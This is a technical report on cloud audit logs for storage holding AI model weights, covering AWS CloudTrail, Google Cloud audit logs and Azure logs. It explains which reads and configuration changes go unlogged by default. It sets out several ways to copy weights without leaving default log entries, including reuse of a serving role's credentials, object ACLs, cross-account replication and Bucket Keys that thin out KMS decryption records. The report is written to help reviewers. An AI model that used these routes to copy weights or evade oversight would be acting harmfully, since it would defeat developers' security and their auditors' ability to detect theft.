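# Audit logs of reads and of configuration changes in cloud storage that holds AI model weights

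## Model weights in cloud storage and the claim that every read was recorded

An audit log records who did what on a computer system, and when. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure all offer audit logs for their object storage services (Amazon S3, Google Cloud Storage and Azure Blob Storage), which keep files as named objects and serve them over web requests. A log of configuration changes shows, for example, that an administrator gave a new account permission to open the storage. A read log shows that an account fetched a particular file. Customers get the log of configuration changes by default but generally have to turn on the read log.

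AI developers keep their models' weights in this kind of storage. A developer may tell an outside reviewer, such as a regulator or an auditor, that it has a record of every read of the weights. Whether that is true depends on many things, including whether someone changed a setting.

### What a thief needs

A model consists of its weights, which are the billions or trillions of numbers it learns in training, and its architecture, which specifies how those numbers fit together. The American research organisation RAND (2024) focused a long study of AI security on the weights because they are the product of everything expensive in a model's development, including computing power, training data and improvements in method. Someone who copies the weights avoids the costs of rebuilding them and needs only the architecture, which RAND notes a thief might be able to infer from the structure of the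 weights, and hardware to run the model on. The thief also escapes the developer's usage limits and customer monitoring, which are part of the service around the model.

Copying also leaves the original in place, and a thief who uses an account that already has permission doesn't have to change any setting. A theft of weights can therefore consist of nothing but reads, in which case a log of configuration changes will contain no trace of it. One complete read is enough, and the developer cannot recall the copy. In 2024, RAND pointed to one certain, irreversible leak of a leading model and a second, more debatable one, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

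### How a model sits in a bucket

Object storage keeps objects in named containers, which Amazon and Google call buckets. The closest Azure equivalent is a container inside a storage account. A large model in a bucket is a set of many files, because the usual software splits it when saving. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual for a widely used library of model code, the library splits any saved model larger than 10 GB into shards of at most 5 GB each by default, and writes an index file that lists which shard holds which parameters. Even BioMistral-7B, a small model by current standards, is split into six shards.

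The companies with the strongest models don't publish their file listings, but anyone can look at the weights of Kimi K3, which the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights take up 1.56 TB, a size that Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, called "hefty". This is roughly four and a half bits per parameter, which fits the 4-bit number format Moonshot used. A copy in a storage bucket at Hugging Face consists of 118 files, with the weights in 96 numbered shards, most of them about 17 GB. The lab's newer model has the same number of parameters, and its page, Moonshot AI's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, has a button for copying it to a bucket. Nobody needs to guard copies of a model that anyone may download, but a closed model of similar size presumably looks much the same in storage.

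A thief needs every shard, since each one holds some of the model's parameters, but doesn't need to fetch them all at once. Ninety-six files fetched over a month, in any order and under several accounts, make up the same model as if they had been fetched in a minute. Looking for one large download therefore isn't enough to determine whether anybody took the weights, and a reviewer has to check every request over the whole life of the files.

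### One legitimate read, step by step

Nearly all reads of model weights are routine. A model must be loaded into the memory of graphics processors (GPUs) before it can answer anything, and that memory is empty when a server starts. *InstantInfer* (2026), a paper on speeding up this loading, lists the common occasions for it: a provider with many models loads one when users request it, a burst of traffic requires extra servers, an update to the weights forces a full reload, or a server restarts after a crash. AWS engineers add in *Fast model loading for AI inference on Amazon EKS* that each new copy of the serving program downloads the weights again by default, even if the previous copy on the same machine loaded the same files minutes earlier. A busy model therefore produces a steady stream of complete, legitimate reads.

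Such a read begins when the serving program starts with the address of a bucket. One common program, vLLM, accepts an Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage address directly, and recent versions also accept an Azure Blob Storage address. vLLM's *Loading models with Run:ai Model Streamer* shows the command.

The program then needs credentials. In *Stream Model Weights to NVIDIA GPU (vLLM) from Azure Blob Storage*, two Microsoft engineers, Deshmukh and Sethuraman (2026), set this up on Azure without giving the program a password or storage key. The program presents a token from its own cluster of servers to Microsoft's identity service. The service is configured to trust that cluster and returns a short-lived token for a managed identity, an account that belongs to software rather than a person. The managed identity is the principal here, meaning the user, role or service account in whose name a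 request is made. An administrator has to give it a role on the storage account beforehand. Deshmukh and Sethuraman chose a role that allows both reading and writing because the same identity also uploads the weights.

When the administrator gives the managed identity its role, that is a control-plane operation, while the program's reads are data-plane operations. The control plane consists of the operations that create, configure or delete resources, and the data plane consists of the operations on the stored content. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* puts creating a bucket in the control plane, and getting and putting objects in the data plane. Once the identity has its role, it can read the weights any number of times without another control-plane operation.

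Once it has its token, the program requests the shards, usually in pieces. A header in a web request can specify a range of bytes, and the storage service then returns only that part of the object. For faster reads, AWS recommends using these range requests over many connections. In the loader that AWS tested, each worker requests the pieces of one shard one after another, while other workers do the same with other shards. The piece size is configurable. A shard of 3.9 GiB (a GiB is about 1.07 GB) takes fifteen requests at 256 MiB each, by the engineers' count, or a single request if the limit is 4 GiB.

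The size of the pieces affects how a complete load appears in the log. By the same arithmetic, loading all of Kimi K3 once would take about 5,800 requests with the small pieces and fewer than 400 with the large ones, for the same bytes. The tuned loader also drops slow requests and sends them again, which adds a few more. When a model is spread over several GPUs, each process may fetch only some of the files, so no single process reads the whole model even though the group does.

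Before answering a request, the storage service checks who is making it and whether they may read the object. AWS says the rules on S3 can be set in identity policies, bucket policies, access point policies, and access control lists on buckets and single objects. If the rules allow the read, the service returns the bytes. A contributor to AWS re:Post, Amazon's question-and-answer site, requested the first two bytes of a 19-byte text file and received them with the status code "206 Partial Content". The contributor used a signed link, a web address that carries its own permission, so anyone who has the link can fetch the object without logging in.

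That leaves the log record, which may never be created. On AWS, CloudTrail records requests. It classes reading an S3 object (the GetObject operation) as a data event, and AWS re:Post's *What are the differences between data events and management events in CloudTrail?* notes that CloudTrail does not log data events by default. AWS explains that CloudTrail logs them only for the objects a customer specifies. AWS's *WKLD.07*, guidance on buckets with sensitive data, shows that reads and writes are selected separately, so a developer could log every upload of weights and no downloads. A program that downloads the weights receives the same bytes whether or not the read is logged.

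Model weights can be loaded from cloud storage quickly. AWS measured 423 seconds to load a 203 GiB model with default settings and about 25 seconds after tuning, on a machine with a very fast network connection. Deshmukh and Sethuraman loaded a 29 GB model in about ten seconds. RAND assumed in 2024 that the size of frontier models makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. That is reasonable for a copy leaving through an office internet connection, but inside a provider's own network, size gives the defender very little extra time. A thief who obtains the serving program's identity can also send the same requests the program sends, and the storage service would normally accept them.

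### The claim and its five conditions

RAND interviewed some thirty experts and drew up five security levels for AI developers. The lowest level, meant to stop amateurs, already includes a log of which account accessed the weights and when. The next level calls for a record of all "sensitive interactions", which include direct access to the weights and access to any code or configuration that affects security. It therefore requires both a read log and a log of configuration changes. The experts largely agreed about these two levels but disagreed a good deal about the higher ones.

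The claim that every read of the weights was recorded is harder to support than it sounds, because of how people use it. An entry in a log is good evidence that a read took place. What a developer usually wants to show is the reverse: the log has no suspicious read in it, so no suspicious read took place. That inference works only if the log is complete. Ten million entries for legitimate loads do nothing for it if one reader came in by a route the log didn't cover. (Even a complete log doesn't stop a theft, and somebody still has to examine it.)

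For the claim to be true, and for a reviewer to be able to use it, five conditions have to hold.

1. The log relied on is a read log. A log of configuration changes can be long, detailed and perfectly kept and still have no entry for the fetching of an object. A developer who points to "the audit log" has to say which log that is.

2. The log covers every bucket, every caller and every kind of request. The callers include employees, the developer's own servers, accounts belonging to other organisations and anyone with a signed link. A range request for part of a shard has to count as well as a request for the whole file, since a thief can assemble the model from parts.

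3. The log ran without gaps, and the developer kept it. The period that matters starts when the first complete copy of the weights arrived in storage. If logging began a month later, or if the developer has since deleted the early records, the claim can cover only what is left. RAND also asks, at its second level, for a store that lets a system add entries but lets nobody edit them.

4. The entries show who read what. A log could contain a line for every read and satisfy the letter of the claim while telling a reviewer almost nothing. An account name and a time are the minimum. For a model in 96 shards a reviewer also needs the name of each object, and preferably the amount of data returned, to work out whether some set of requests adds up to a whole model. The account name has to mean something too: in the Azure set-up above, the upload job and the serving program use the same identity.

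5. Nobody could read a copy outside the logged buckets. A bucket's log covers requests to that bucket, and weights travel. The older way of loading a model, which Deshmukh and Sethuraman wanted to replace, first writes all of the weights to the server's local disk. RAND accepts that researchers may make untracked copies inside a company's network, but wants the company either to block copies that break its security rules or to search for them regularly, because a thief who finds one less secure copy has no need to go near the guarded one.

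## Which operations are logged by default and which are not

AWS, Google Cloud and Azure sort requests into classes, and the class mostly determines whether a request is logged. By default, none of the three logs object downloads, and all three generally log changes to who may read a whole bucket. They treat some other requests differently, such as looking up a bucket's access rules. Some configuration changes also let a person read the weights later without those reads appearing in the developer's log.

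### AWS: management events and data events

AWS divides CloudTrail's records into four categories. The two relevant here are management events, which record control-plane operations, and data events, which record data-plane operations. For S3, requests about a bucket are mostly management events, and requests about an object are mostly data events. AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events* lists CreateBucket, DeleteBucket and PutBucketPolicy (which sets a bucket's access rules) among the bucket-level calls that CloudTrail logs by default.

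There are exceptions, so a reviewer can't rely on an operation's name to tell its class. CloudTrail treats an OPTIONS request about an object as a bucket-level action because the request checks a setting of the bucket. It classifies HeadBucket, which checks whether a bucket exists and whether the caller may use it, as a data event despite its name. Neither request returns any weights.

The default log on AWS is the CloudTrail event history. According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*, every account has this log from the start, at no charge, and nobody can alter it. It holds the past 90 days of management events but no data events, such as object reads. Customers who turn on data events receive them somewhere else, so a developer who shows a reviewer the Event history page isn't showing any object reads, even if the developer logs all of them.

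Each search of the event history covers one account and one Region (AWS's name for a geographic group of data centres). A developer with weights in three accounts, each using two Regions, would need six searches to find every recent policy change. Entries also last only 90 days, and a developer may keep a model for much longer. The entry for a bucket policy change made on 1 March is gone by the end of May.

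For a longer record, the customer creates a trail, which delivers events to a bucket as they occur. A new trail doesn't log data events unless the customer adds them. Every AWS customer has CloudTrail, but even a developer with a trail may never have logged a download. AWS's *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 2* shows the customer selecting data events, choosing S3 as the resource type and picking all events or a narrower set. The trail starts logging immediately, but the customer can't recover earlier reads from the event history, which doesn't record them.

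AWS's pages conflict on whether the event history includes requests that only read configuration, such as GetBucketPolicy, which displays a bucket's access rules. In its FAQ, AWS limits the history to events that create, modify or delete something, and tells customers to set up a trail for read-only activity. But AWS's *View event history* says that the event history page hides read-only events by default with a filter that users can clear, which suggests that the history includes them. The Japanese edition of the S3 guide, *Amazon S3 CloudTrail イベント*, also lists GetBucketPolicy among the bucket-level actions that CloudTrail logs by default.

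The FAQ is probably out of date or too loosely worded on this point. Some doubt remains because AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail event logging for S3 buckets and objects* says that not all bucket-level actions appear in the event history. Anyone looking for a GetBucketPolicy entry should at least clear the filter first.

AWS has recently changed some of the products around CloudTrail, but its *Logging data events* still described data events as off by default in August 2026. In December 2025, AWS (2025) made it simpler to collect CloudTrail events from a whole organisation in CloudWatch, its monitoring service, though the customer still has to configure the collection. CloudTrail Lake, a service for storing and searching events, closed to new customers on 31 May 2026, according to AWS's *CloudTrail Lake availability change*. Existing customers can still use it, so some developers may have their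 read logs there and others in ordinary buckets or CloudWatch.

### Google Cloud: four permission types

On Google Cloud, the class of a request depends on the permission that Google checks before carrying it out. Each permission has a type, and Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs* defines four of them:

- ADMIN_WRITE is for writing metadata or configuration.
- ADMIN_READ is for reading metadata or configuration.
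- DATA_READ is for reading data that users have provided.
- DATA_WRITE is for writing data that users have provided.

ADMIN_WRITE operations go into the Admin Activity log, which is on by default and can't be turned off. The other types go into the Data Access log, which in September 2026 was still off by default for every Google Cloud service except some parts of BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. An administrator can turn on each type separately, for one project or a whole organisation, and can exempt chosen principals from logging. A project can't turn off a type that its organisation has turned on.

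Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage* classifies setting a bucket's access policy as ADMIN_WRITE, viewing the policy as ADMIN_READ, fetching an object's content as DATA_READ, and uploading an object as DATA_WRITE. By default, Google Cloud logs configuration changes but not reads of configuration or objects, so the common claim that cloud providers log the control plane by default is only partly true there.

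On Google Cloud, the Logs Viewer role shows Admin Activity entries, but a reviewer needs the Private Logs Viewer role to see Data Access entries in Google's standard log stores. A search for reads may find nothing because nobody read the bucket, because nobody turned on the log, or because the reviewer lacks permission to see the entries. The reviewer should check the logging configuration and their own role before drawing any conclusion from an empty result.

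### Azure: the activity log and resource logs

Azure's default log is the activity log. Microsoft's *Activity log in Azure Monitor* describes it as a record of management operations on Azure resources, also called control-plane operations. Entries usually come from creating, updating or deleting something, or from starting an action. The log "doesn't typically capture read operations", according to Microsoft. Azure keeps the entries for 90 days without charge, and customers can't change or delete them during that time.

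Operations inside a resource go into resource logs instead. Microsoft doesn't collect these by default, so the customer has to create a diagnostic setting that specifies which logs to collect and where to send them. Microsoft's *Azure Blob Storage monitoring data reference* lists three categories of resource log, StorageRead, StorageWrite and StorageDelete, and marks all three as having export costs.

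The name "activity log" is misleading because most people would count downloading a model as activity, but the log doesn't record downloads. A developer who offers it as a record of access to the weights may be making an honest mistake. The reviewer should ask for the diagnostic setting and check that it includes StorageRead, not only StorageWrite and StorageDelete.

### Listing, metadata and uploads

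Before copying a model, an intruder may have to find it. On AWS, ListBuckets returns the names of an account's buckets, and ListObjects returns the names of the objects in one bucket. AWS's *Amazon S3 Protection in Amazon GuardDuty* classifies ListBuckets as a management event and ListObjects as a data event. By default, AWS may therefore log an intruder's request to list buckets, but not a request to list the objects in one. Google Cloud logs neither operation by default, because listing buckets is ADMIN_READ and listing objects is DATA_READ. On Azure, listing the objects in a container is a request to the storage service itself, so it belongs in the resource logs, whose three categories are all off by default.

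Metadata is information about an object, such as its size, rather than its content. It can reveal what is stored, since ninety-six numbered objects of about 17 GB each are very likely a large model. On AWS, the usual request for an object's metadata is HeadObject, which is a data event. AWS suggests that customers who log data events can exclude HeadObject to save money, because these requests are numerous and each has little value. A developer who does this can still have a complete record of downloads, because HeadObject returns none of the object's content, but loses a possible early sign that someone was looking for weights. Google Cloud classes fetching an object's metadata as DATA_READ, the same type as fetching its content.

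An intruder may not need to list the stored files to find a model's weights. The index file that comes with a split model names every shard, so an intruder who knows where that file is can read it and then request the shards directly. A customer who watches only for listing requests would miss these reads.

All three providers also leave uploads and deletions of objects out of the default log. A reviewer wants to see reads from the date the first complete copy of the weights arrived in a bucket, but can't find that date in the default log. The reviewer also can't tell from it whether an employee uploaded a second copy to another existing bucket. If the employee made a new bucket for the copy, the default log on AWS or Google Cloud would record the bucket's creation but not the uploads to it.

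### Changes that open a route to reading

Suppose an administrator edits a bucket's policy on AWS so that an outside account can read it, then restores the old policy an hour later. The event history has two PutBucketPolicy entries. A reviewer can tell from these that the outside account could have read the weights for an hour, but not how much it read, if anything. An hour is plenty of time to read them all at the loading speeds AWS measured. Such entries help an investigator decide where to look. Google Cloud's default log also records the setting of a bucket's policy but not the reads that follow.

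The default log misses changes to access rules on single objects. AWS treats setting an object's access control list (ACL) as an object-level call, and its list of bucket-level actions includes PutBucketAcl but no equivalent for objects. In a bucket that uses ACLs, a principal with enough permission could open 96 shards to another account, one by one, and leave nothing in the event history.

Google Cloud classes the same change as ADMIN_WRITE, so it goes into the log that is always on. The exception is an access control list that the user sets while creating an object, which that log does not record. The upload is classed as DATA_WRITE, which is not logged by default. If a bucket permits such lists on objects, someone could therefore upload a copy of a shard that an outsider could read immediately, and Google's default log would record neither the upload nor the permission.

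A replication rule on an S3 bucket makes S3 copy new objects to a second bucket, which can belong to a different account. Setting up the rule (PutBucketReplication) is a management event, so it appears in the event history for 90 days. Once the rule is in place, S3 copies each new version of the model that the developer saves to the original bucket, without anyone having to download it.

The owner of the second bucket can then read the copy freely. CloudTrail delivers records of object requests to the requester's account and the bucket owner's account. When an outsider reads from their own bucket, both are the outsider's account, so the developer receives no record of these reads even if it logs every data event on its own buckets. The PutBucketReplication entry appears before the loss and may be the clearest warning in the default log.

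*AWS S3 Bucket Replicated to Another Account*, a detection rule published by the security software company Elastic, searches CloudTrail logs for replication to another account and flags it as possible exfiltration, the removal of data by an intruder. Elastic rates the severity as medium because companies with many AWS accounts often replicate data between them for backup or disaster recovery. It advises checking whether the destination is approved, so the rule isn't much help unless the developer has a list of approved destinations.

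Google's table of storage operations doesn't list a replication rule of this kind, but it does list copying objects. Google treats a copy as both a read and a write, and logs it as a DATA_READ entry and a DATA_WRITE entry. Both types of logging are off by default. If DATA_READ logging is on, its entry can include the name of the destination bucket, which an investigator would want to know. With the default settings, a person can copy the weights from one existing Google bucket to another without leaving a log entry.

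Azure can also replicate objects between storage accounts. A replication rule is part of a storage account's configuration, so by Microsoft's general definition, creating one should leave an entry in the activity log. As on AWS, that entry would cover the creation of the rule, not later reads of the copy.

### A worked example

In the table, one principal already has permission to read and administer a bucket. The principal looks up the bucket's access policy, lists its contents, downloads all 96 shards of a model, and then changes the policy so that an outside account can read the bucket. Only the default logs are on. For Azure, "policy" means the role assignments on a storage account.

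| Step | AWS event history | Google Cloud Admin Activity log | Azure activity log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views the access policy | Probably logged, but the page hides it until the user clears a filter | Not logged (ADMIN_READ) | Usually not logged |
| Lists the objects | Not logged (data event) | Not logged (DATA_READ) | Not logged (resource log) |
| Downloads all 96 shards | Not logged (data events) | Not logged (DATA_READ) | Not logged (resource log) |
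| Changes the policy | Logged (management event) | Logged (ADMIN_WRITE) | Logged, as a new role assignment |

The download alone could take thousands of requests, but the AWS event history would have at most two entries for the whole sequence, and the default logs of Google Cloud and Azure would probably have one each.

The entry for the policy change could also mislead an investigator. Suppose the principal finished downloading the weights at 14:50 and changed the policy at 15:00. An investigator who starts from the default log would naturally check what the outside account read after 15:00. If it read nothing, the investigator might conclude that the weights are safe, even though the principal had downloaded a complete copy before the first suspicious entry.

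A more careful thief would skip the last step. AWS would then log, at most, one record of somebody viewing a policy, which administrators do for ordinary reasons. Google Cloud would log nothing, and Azure probably nothing.

Turning on the read log fills in the middle two rows. The developer needs to enable data events for the bucket on AWS, DATA_READ on Google Cloud, or StorageRead on Azure. This doesn't always fill in the first row, because Google Cloud records who viewed the policy only if a separate setting, ADMIN_READ, is on.

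### Traces of reads outside the read log

Azure automatically collects some metrics on storage use, including reads. The *monitoring data reference* lists a count of requests and a total of bytes sent out, both sampled every minute. Azure breaks these down by operation and by authentication method (for example, account key, shared access signature or no credentials), but not by user or object. The byte count includes traffic that stays within Azure, so it includes weights that a thief copies to a rented machine in the same cloud.

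This helps more when the storage account is quiet. If servers load a 1.56 TB model a thousand times in a month, one extra load raises the total by 0.1 per cent, an increase that crashes and repeated requests could easily cause. For an old model in an account that nobody is supposed to use, 1.56 TB going out in an afternoon would be hard to miss. If the developer has kept the figures, they can therefore support a claim that nobody read an idle copy in full, but they can't show who read a busy one.

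GuardDuty, AWS's threat-detection service, has an option that analyses S3 data events, including reads, even if the customer has never turned on data event logging. Reads can therefore be monitored without the customer keeping a log of them. AWS's *GuardDuty S3 Protection* explains that this option comes on by default, with a 30-day free trial, when a customer first enables GuardDuty in a Region. After the trial, AWS charges for the option until the customer disables it.

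GuardDuty produces a finding when it detects a possible threat, but it doesn't give the customer a list of the reads it analysed. A thief who sends the same requests as the serving program, from the same machines, might not trigger a finding. GuardDuty also doesn't analyse requests from callers without credentials. A developer's report that GuardDuty found nothing is therefore weaker evidence than a read log, in which a reviewer can count the shards that were read.

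The AWS event history may hold indirect evidence of some reads. S3 may need AWS's key management service to decrypt an object before returning it, and the event history includes that service's records, which customers can't exclude.

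## Decryption records as a partial default trace of reads

AWS customers can sometimes work out who read an object even if they never turned on data events. If the object is encrypted with a key in AWS's Key Management Service (KMS), S3 has to call KMS to decrypt it, and CloudTrail logs the call as a management event. This is the main objection to the claim that reads leave no default record on AWS, and it is right about some buckets, but several common settings weaken or remove the trace.

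### How a read produces a Decrypt entry

In encryption with KMS, a data key encrypts the object, and a second key, held in KMS, encrypts the data key. According to AWS, when someone uploads a shard, KMS generates a data key and sends S3 a plain copy and an encrypted copy. S3 encrypts the shard with the plain copy, removes that copy from memory as soon as possible, and stores the encrypted copy with the shard as metadata.

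To read the shard later, S3 sends the encrypted data key to KMS in a Decrypt request. KMS returns the plain data key, and S3 decrypts the shard and discards the key, so it has to call KMS again for the next read. According to AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys*, S3 calls KMS for every request against an object encrypted this way unless the customer uses Bucket Keys.

The object's name appears in the log as part of the encryption context, a set of labels that S3 attaches when it encrypts an object and must repeat exactly to decrypt it. By default, the label is the object's full AWS name, including its bucket and path. The label isn't secret, and AWS suggests using it to find the relevant requests in CloudTrail.

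S3 calls KMS, but the log entry shows the reader's identity. AWS's *Forward access sessions* (2025) describes how one AWS service passes on the caller's identity and permissions when it calls another to complete a request. A reader therefore needs permission both to use the key and to read the object.

AWS publishes a sample entry for a person fetching a log file from S3. It contains the role (Admin), the access key ID, the full path of the file, the time of the read and the time the session began, about 22 minutes earlier. It has "AWS Internal" in place of the caller's network address, so if a thief copied the serving program's credentials to another machine and used them there, the resulting entries would look much like the program's own.

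The sample also has no field for the amount of data, so a reviewer can't distinguish a request for two bytes of a shard from a request for all 17 GB. A Decrypt entry can also come from an upload rather than a read. AWS's *Why can't I upload a large file to Amazon S3* explains that uploading a large file in parts requires decryption, because S3 has to decrypt the parts before assembling them. The developer's own upload job could therefore produce Decrypt entries for every shard.

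The absence of entries is better evidence. In this set-up, S3 must get the data key from KMS before it can return readable weights. If CloudTrail recorded every call and no Decrypt entry contains a shard's name, a developer can conclude without a read log that nobody read that shard from that bucket during the period.

Decrypt entries can also help trace reads by outside accounts. In the earlier example, an administrator opened a bucket to an outside account for an hour, and the default log showed only the two policy changes. If the developer owns the KMS key, Decrypt entries could show which shards the outside account requested, because AWS logs successful calls from another account in both the caller's account and the key owner's. AWS logs refused calls only in the caller's account, so the developer wouldn't see failed attempts. The developer also wouldn't see later reads of a copy that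 the outsider keeps under their own key, because those reads don't involve the developer's account.

CloudTrail marks Decrypt as read-only, so a reviewer has to clear the event history's default filter to see these entries. The key must be in the same Region as the bucket, so the reviewer knows which Region to search.

### Simon Data's list of objects in use

AWS's *Reduce encryption costs by using Amazon S3 Bucket Keys on existing objects* describes how Simon Data, a marketing data company, used KMS entries to identify which of its objects had been in use. The company had billions of encrypted objects in S3 and was paying a lot for KMS requests. S3 Bucket Keys reduce those requests, but converting each object costs money, so Simon Data wanted to turn the feature on only for objects still in use.

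Simon Data already had a trail, so it queried the trail's files and extracted the object name from the encryption context in each KMS entry. It then took the objects that had caused KMS requests in the previous three months and copied each one in place with the new setting. The company applied the change to hundreds of millions of files, and its monthly KMS spending fell by over 80 per cent.

The case shows that the trace works at a very large scale, and a developer could search for its weight shards in the same way. But the query in AWS's article needs changes before anyone uses it for a security review. It searches for entries from "SSE-KMS.amazonaws.com", while AWS gives the source as "kms.amazonaws.com". This looks like a find-and-replace error. A reviewer who copied the query would probably get an empty result and might conclude that nobody had read the weights. The query also doesn't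 select Decrypt entries, so it can list objects that somebody only uploaded. Finally, it doesn't return roles or times, which a reviewer would need even though Simon Data didn't.

Simon Data used the trace to save money through a conversion that also removed much of the trace. The same query would find far fewer reads afterward, partly because it discards any entry that contains a bucket's name but no object's name.

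### What Bucket Keys do to the trace

With a Bucket Key, KMS generates a short-lived key for the bucket, which S3 stores. S3 can use this key to handle the data keys of many objects without calling KMS for each one. When a request uses the stored key, CloudTrail therefore has no KMS call to record. AWS advertises a reduction in KMS request costs of up to 99 per cent, which comes from making fewer requests.

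The remaining entries are also less informative because S3 uses the bucket's name as the encryption context instead of the object's. An entry shows that a role used the bucket's key, but not which object it requested.

Part of the trace remains because S3 fetches the bucket-level key at least once for each requester. AWS says it does this so that CloudTrail captures the requester's access to the key. AWS treats different roles or accounts as different requesters, and does the same when one role is used with different scoping policies (limits on what a particular session may do). An unfamiliar role or an outside account should therefore still appear in the log, though the developer can't tell whether it read one shard or all of them.

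To find out which kind of trace exists, a reviewer should check the shards themselves, since S3's response to a read or metadata request shows whether an object uses a Bucket Key. The bucket's current setting isn't reliable evidence, because turning on Bucket Keys affects only new objects and whoever uploads an object can override the setting for it. AWS's *SSEKMSEncryption* also describes an option to use a Bucket Key when updating an object's encryption. According to AWS, CloudTrail records changes to the bucket's default encryption as PutBucketEncryption, which helps to establish what the setting was at an earlier date. Directory buckets, a separate type of S3 bucket, use the bucket's name as the encryption context by default, as AWS notes, so their entries don't identify shards either.

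### An example with 200 shards

Suppose one role reads all 200 shards of a model, with one request per shard, and the customer has not turned on data events. The table shows roughly what CloudTrail would record.

| How S3 encrypted the shards | New Decrypt entries | Name in the entries |
|---|---|---|
| KMS key, no Bucket Key | About 200 | Each shard |
| KMS key with a Bucket Key, role has not read the bucket recently | One, or a few | The bucket |
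| KMS key with a Bucket Key, role read the bucket minutes earlier | Possibly none | None |
| S3's own keys | None | None |

In the first case, a reviewer can compare the 200 names with the model's index file and conclude that the role probably read the whole model. The reviewer should count distinct names rather than entries, because a loader that fetches each shard in fifteen pieces, as in the AWS test, would produce about 3,000 entries for the same 200 names.

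A 99 per cent reduction would leave two entries out of 200, which fits the second case. The number of entries depends partly on when the developer uploaded the shards, because S3 may have used different bucket-level keys at different times. Reading a single shard could leave the same entry as reading all 200.

The third case is the worst for a developer who relies on this trace. The servers that run a popular model read its weights constantly, so S3 will often have a bucket-level key ready for their role. A thief who uses the same role while that key is available could copy the entire model without causing a new KMS call.

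### Encryption with S3's own keys

The last row of the table is the default. Since 5 January 2023, S3 has automatically encrypted all new uploads, and AWS says it uses keys managed by S3 unless the customer specifies otherwise. The exchange with KMS described above applies to KMS keys. With S3's own keys, S3 does not need to call KMS on the reader's behalf, so a read should leave no Decrypt entry in the customer's log. Prowler, a cloud security tool, flags buckets that use this default, citing the lack of a KMS audit trail as one reason.

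A customer who leaves both logging and encryption at their defaults therefore gets no record of reads. The objection applies only to customers who have changed the encryption. They don't need to create a key. If they choose KMS without specifying one, S3 creates an "AWS managed key" in their account. In *Auditing KMS AWS owned key* on re:Post, one user reported seeing Decrypt entries for this kind of key in the default log. The similar names are easy to confuse, so a reviewer who hears that "AWS manages the encryption" should ask whether the key is in KMS.

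A developer with valuable weights may well have chosen a KMS key for other reasons, such as being able to disable it. Prowler recommends using a KMS key for sensitive data, but it also recommends considering Bucket Keys to control the cost. A developer who follows both recommendations will have fewer decryption records of reads.

### Trails without KMS events

A developer who wants to find Decrypt entries more than 90 days old needs a trail. Trails include KMS events by default, but customers can exclude them and might do so to save money. According to AWS's *Logging management events* (2025), encryption and decryption operations typically make up more than 99 per cent of KMS events and can add a lot to the bill of a customer with more than one trail. Servers that load a model the size of Kimi K3 a thousand times a month in small pieces make about 5.8 million requests, and without Bucket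 Keys each request could produce a KMS event.

The exclusion covers all KMS events. A customer who wants to keep the rare and important ones, such as the deletion of a key, can instead set the trail to log only write events. CloudTrail classes Decrypt as a read event, so this setting also removes the trace of reads, even though the trail still appears to include KMS.

Neither setting affects the event history, but it keeps entries for only 90 days, after which any that the trail left out are lost. AWS logs the exclusion of KMS events as a PutEventSelectors event and advises looking for one when KMS events are missing. A reviewer who finds no Decrypt entries from last year should check the trail's settings for that year before concluding that nobody read the weights.

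### Key records on Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud has no comparable default record. It encrypts stored objects with its own keys unless the customer chooses otherwise, and Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service encryption*, updated in April 2026, shows that customers can't log access to those keys. Customers can log access to keys they manage themselves, but Google doesn't log decryption with those keys by default, because Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service audit logging* classes Decrypt as DATA_READ, the same type as fetching an object's content.

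A reviewer would also learn less from the key service's log, if it were turned on, than from the AWS entries. According to Google Cloud, a service agent, which is an account that belongs to Cloud Storage, decrypts objects for readers. An entry would therefore presumably show the agent's identity instead of the reader's. The entries have a field for context supplied by the caller, but Google doesn't specify in its list of audited operations whether Cloud Storage puts the object's name there. An administrator who is willing to turn on DATA_READ would do better to turn it on for Cloud Storage, where the log records the read itself.

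On Azure, decryption records can't trace individual reads. A customer can keep a key in Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's key service, but that key protects a single encryption key for the whole storage account. According to Microsoft, when Azure Storage needs the account's key, it sends Key Vault a request to unwrap it, using a managed identity that the customer has set up for this purpose. The request therefore doesn't identify the shard being read or the reader.

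Azure doesn't log these requests to Key Vault by default. As with storage, customers need a diagnostic setting to record them, according to Microsoft's *Audit Key Vault Data Access*. They also have to enable logging separately for each vault, according to other Microsoft documentation. Microsoft lists the time, the operation, and the caller's address and identity among the details in each entry, but for storage encryption the caller is Azure Storage rather than whoever read the data. For an idle account, the count of bytes sent out, which Azure keeps by default, is more useful.

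## What it costs to log every read of the weights

Logging every read of a model's weights is inexpensive. On AWS, recording 10,000 complete loads of a one-terabyte model costs about $1,250, and less if the loading program reads in larger pieces.

### Why providers leave read logs off

Logging every read is costly mainly because of the volume. An administrator might change a bucket's policy a few times a year, while servers might read objects from it thousands of times a minute. AWS describes data events as often high-volume and warns customers to consider how long they keep logging them for a busy bucket. Dev Notes Hub's *Audit Logs*, a set of study notes on Google Cloud, says Data Access logs are off by default because of their size.

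Larger logs cost more, and the logs that cloud providers offer for free are small. Microsoft doesn't charge for the monitoring features that Azure turns on by default, but it says log ingestion (taking in log data) is the largest monitoring charge for most customers. Google keeps its always-on logs for 400 days at no charge. A provider that turned on read logs for every customer would have to absorb a large cost or bill customers for something they hadn't ordered.

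AWS charges $0.10 per 100,000 data events that a trail delivers, with no free copy. The first copy of management events is free, and further copies cost $2.00 per 100,000 events. Logging a read therefore costs one-twentieth as much as logging a second copy of a policy change, and read logging gets expensive only because there are so many reads.

### One terabyte on AWS

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters stored at one byte each, so its weights take up 1 TB. The program that loads them requests 8 MB at a time.

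- One load takes 1,000,000 MB ÷ 8 MB = 125,000 requests.
- Logging them costs 125,000 ÷ 100,000 × $0.10 = $0.125, or about 13 cents.
- Ten thousand loads in a month produce 1.25 billion events and cost $1,250.

This assumes that every range request produces its own event. It should, because CloudTrail records each S3 call separately, and each range request is its own GetObject call. A developer can check by reading one object in ten pieces and counting the log entries.

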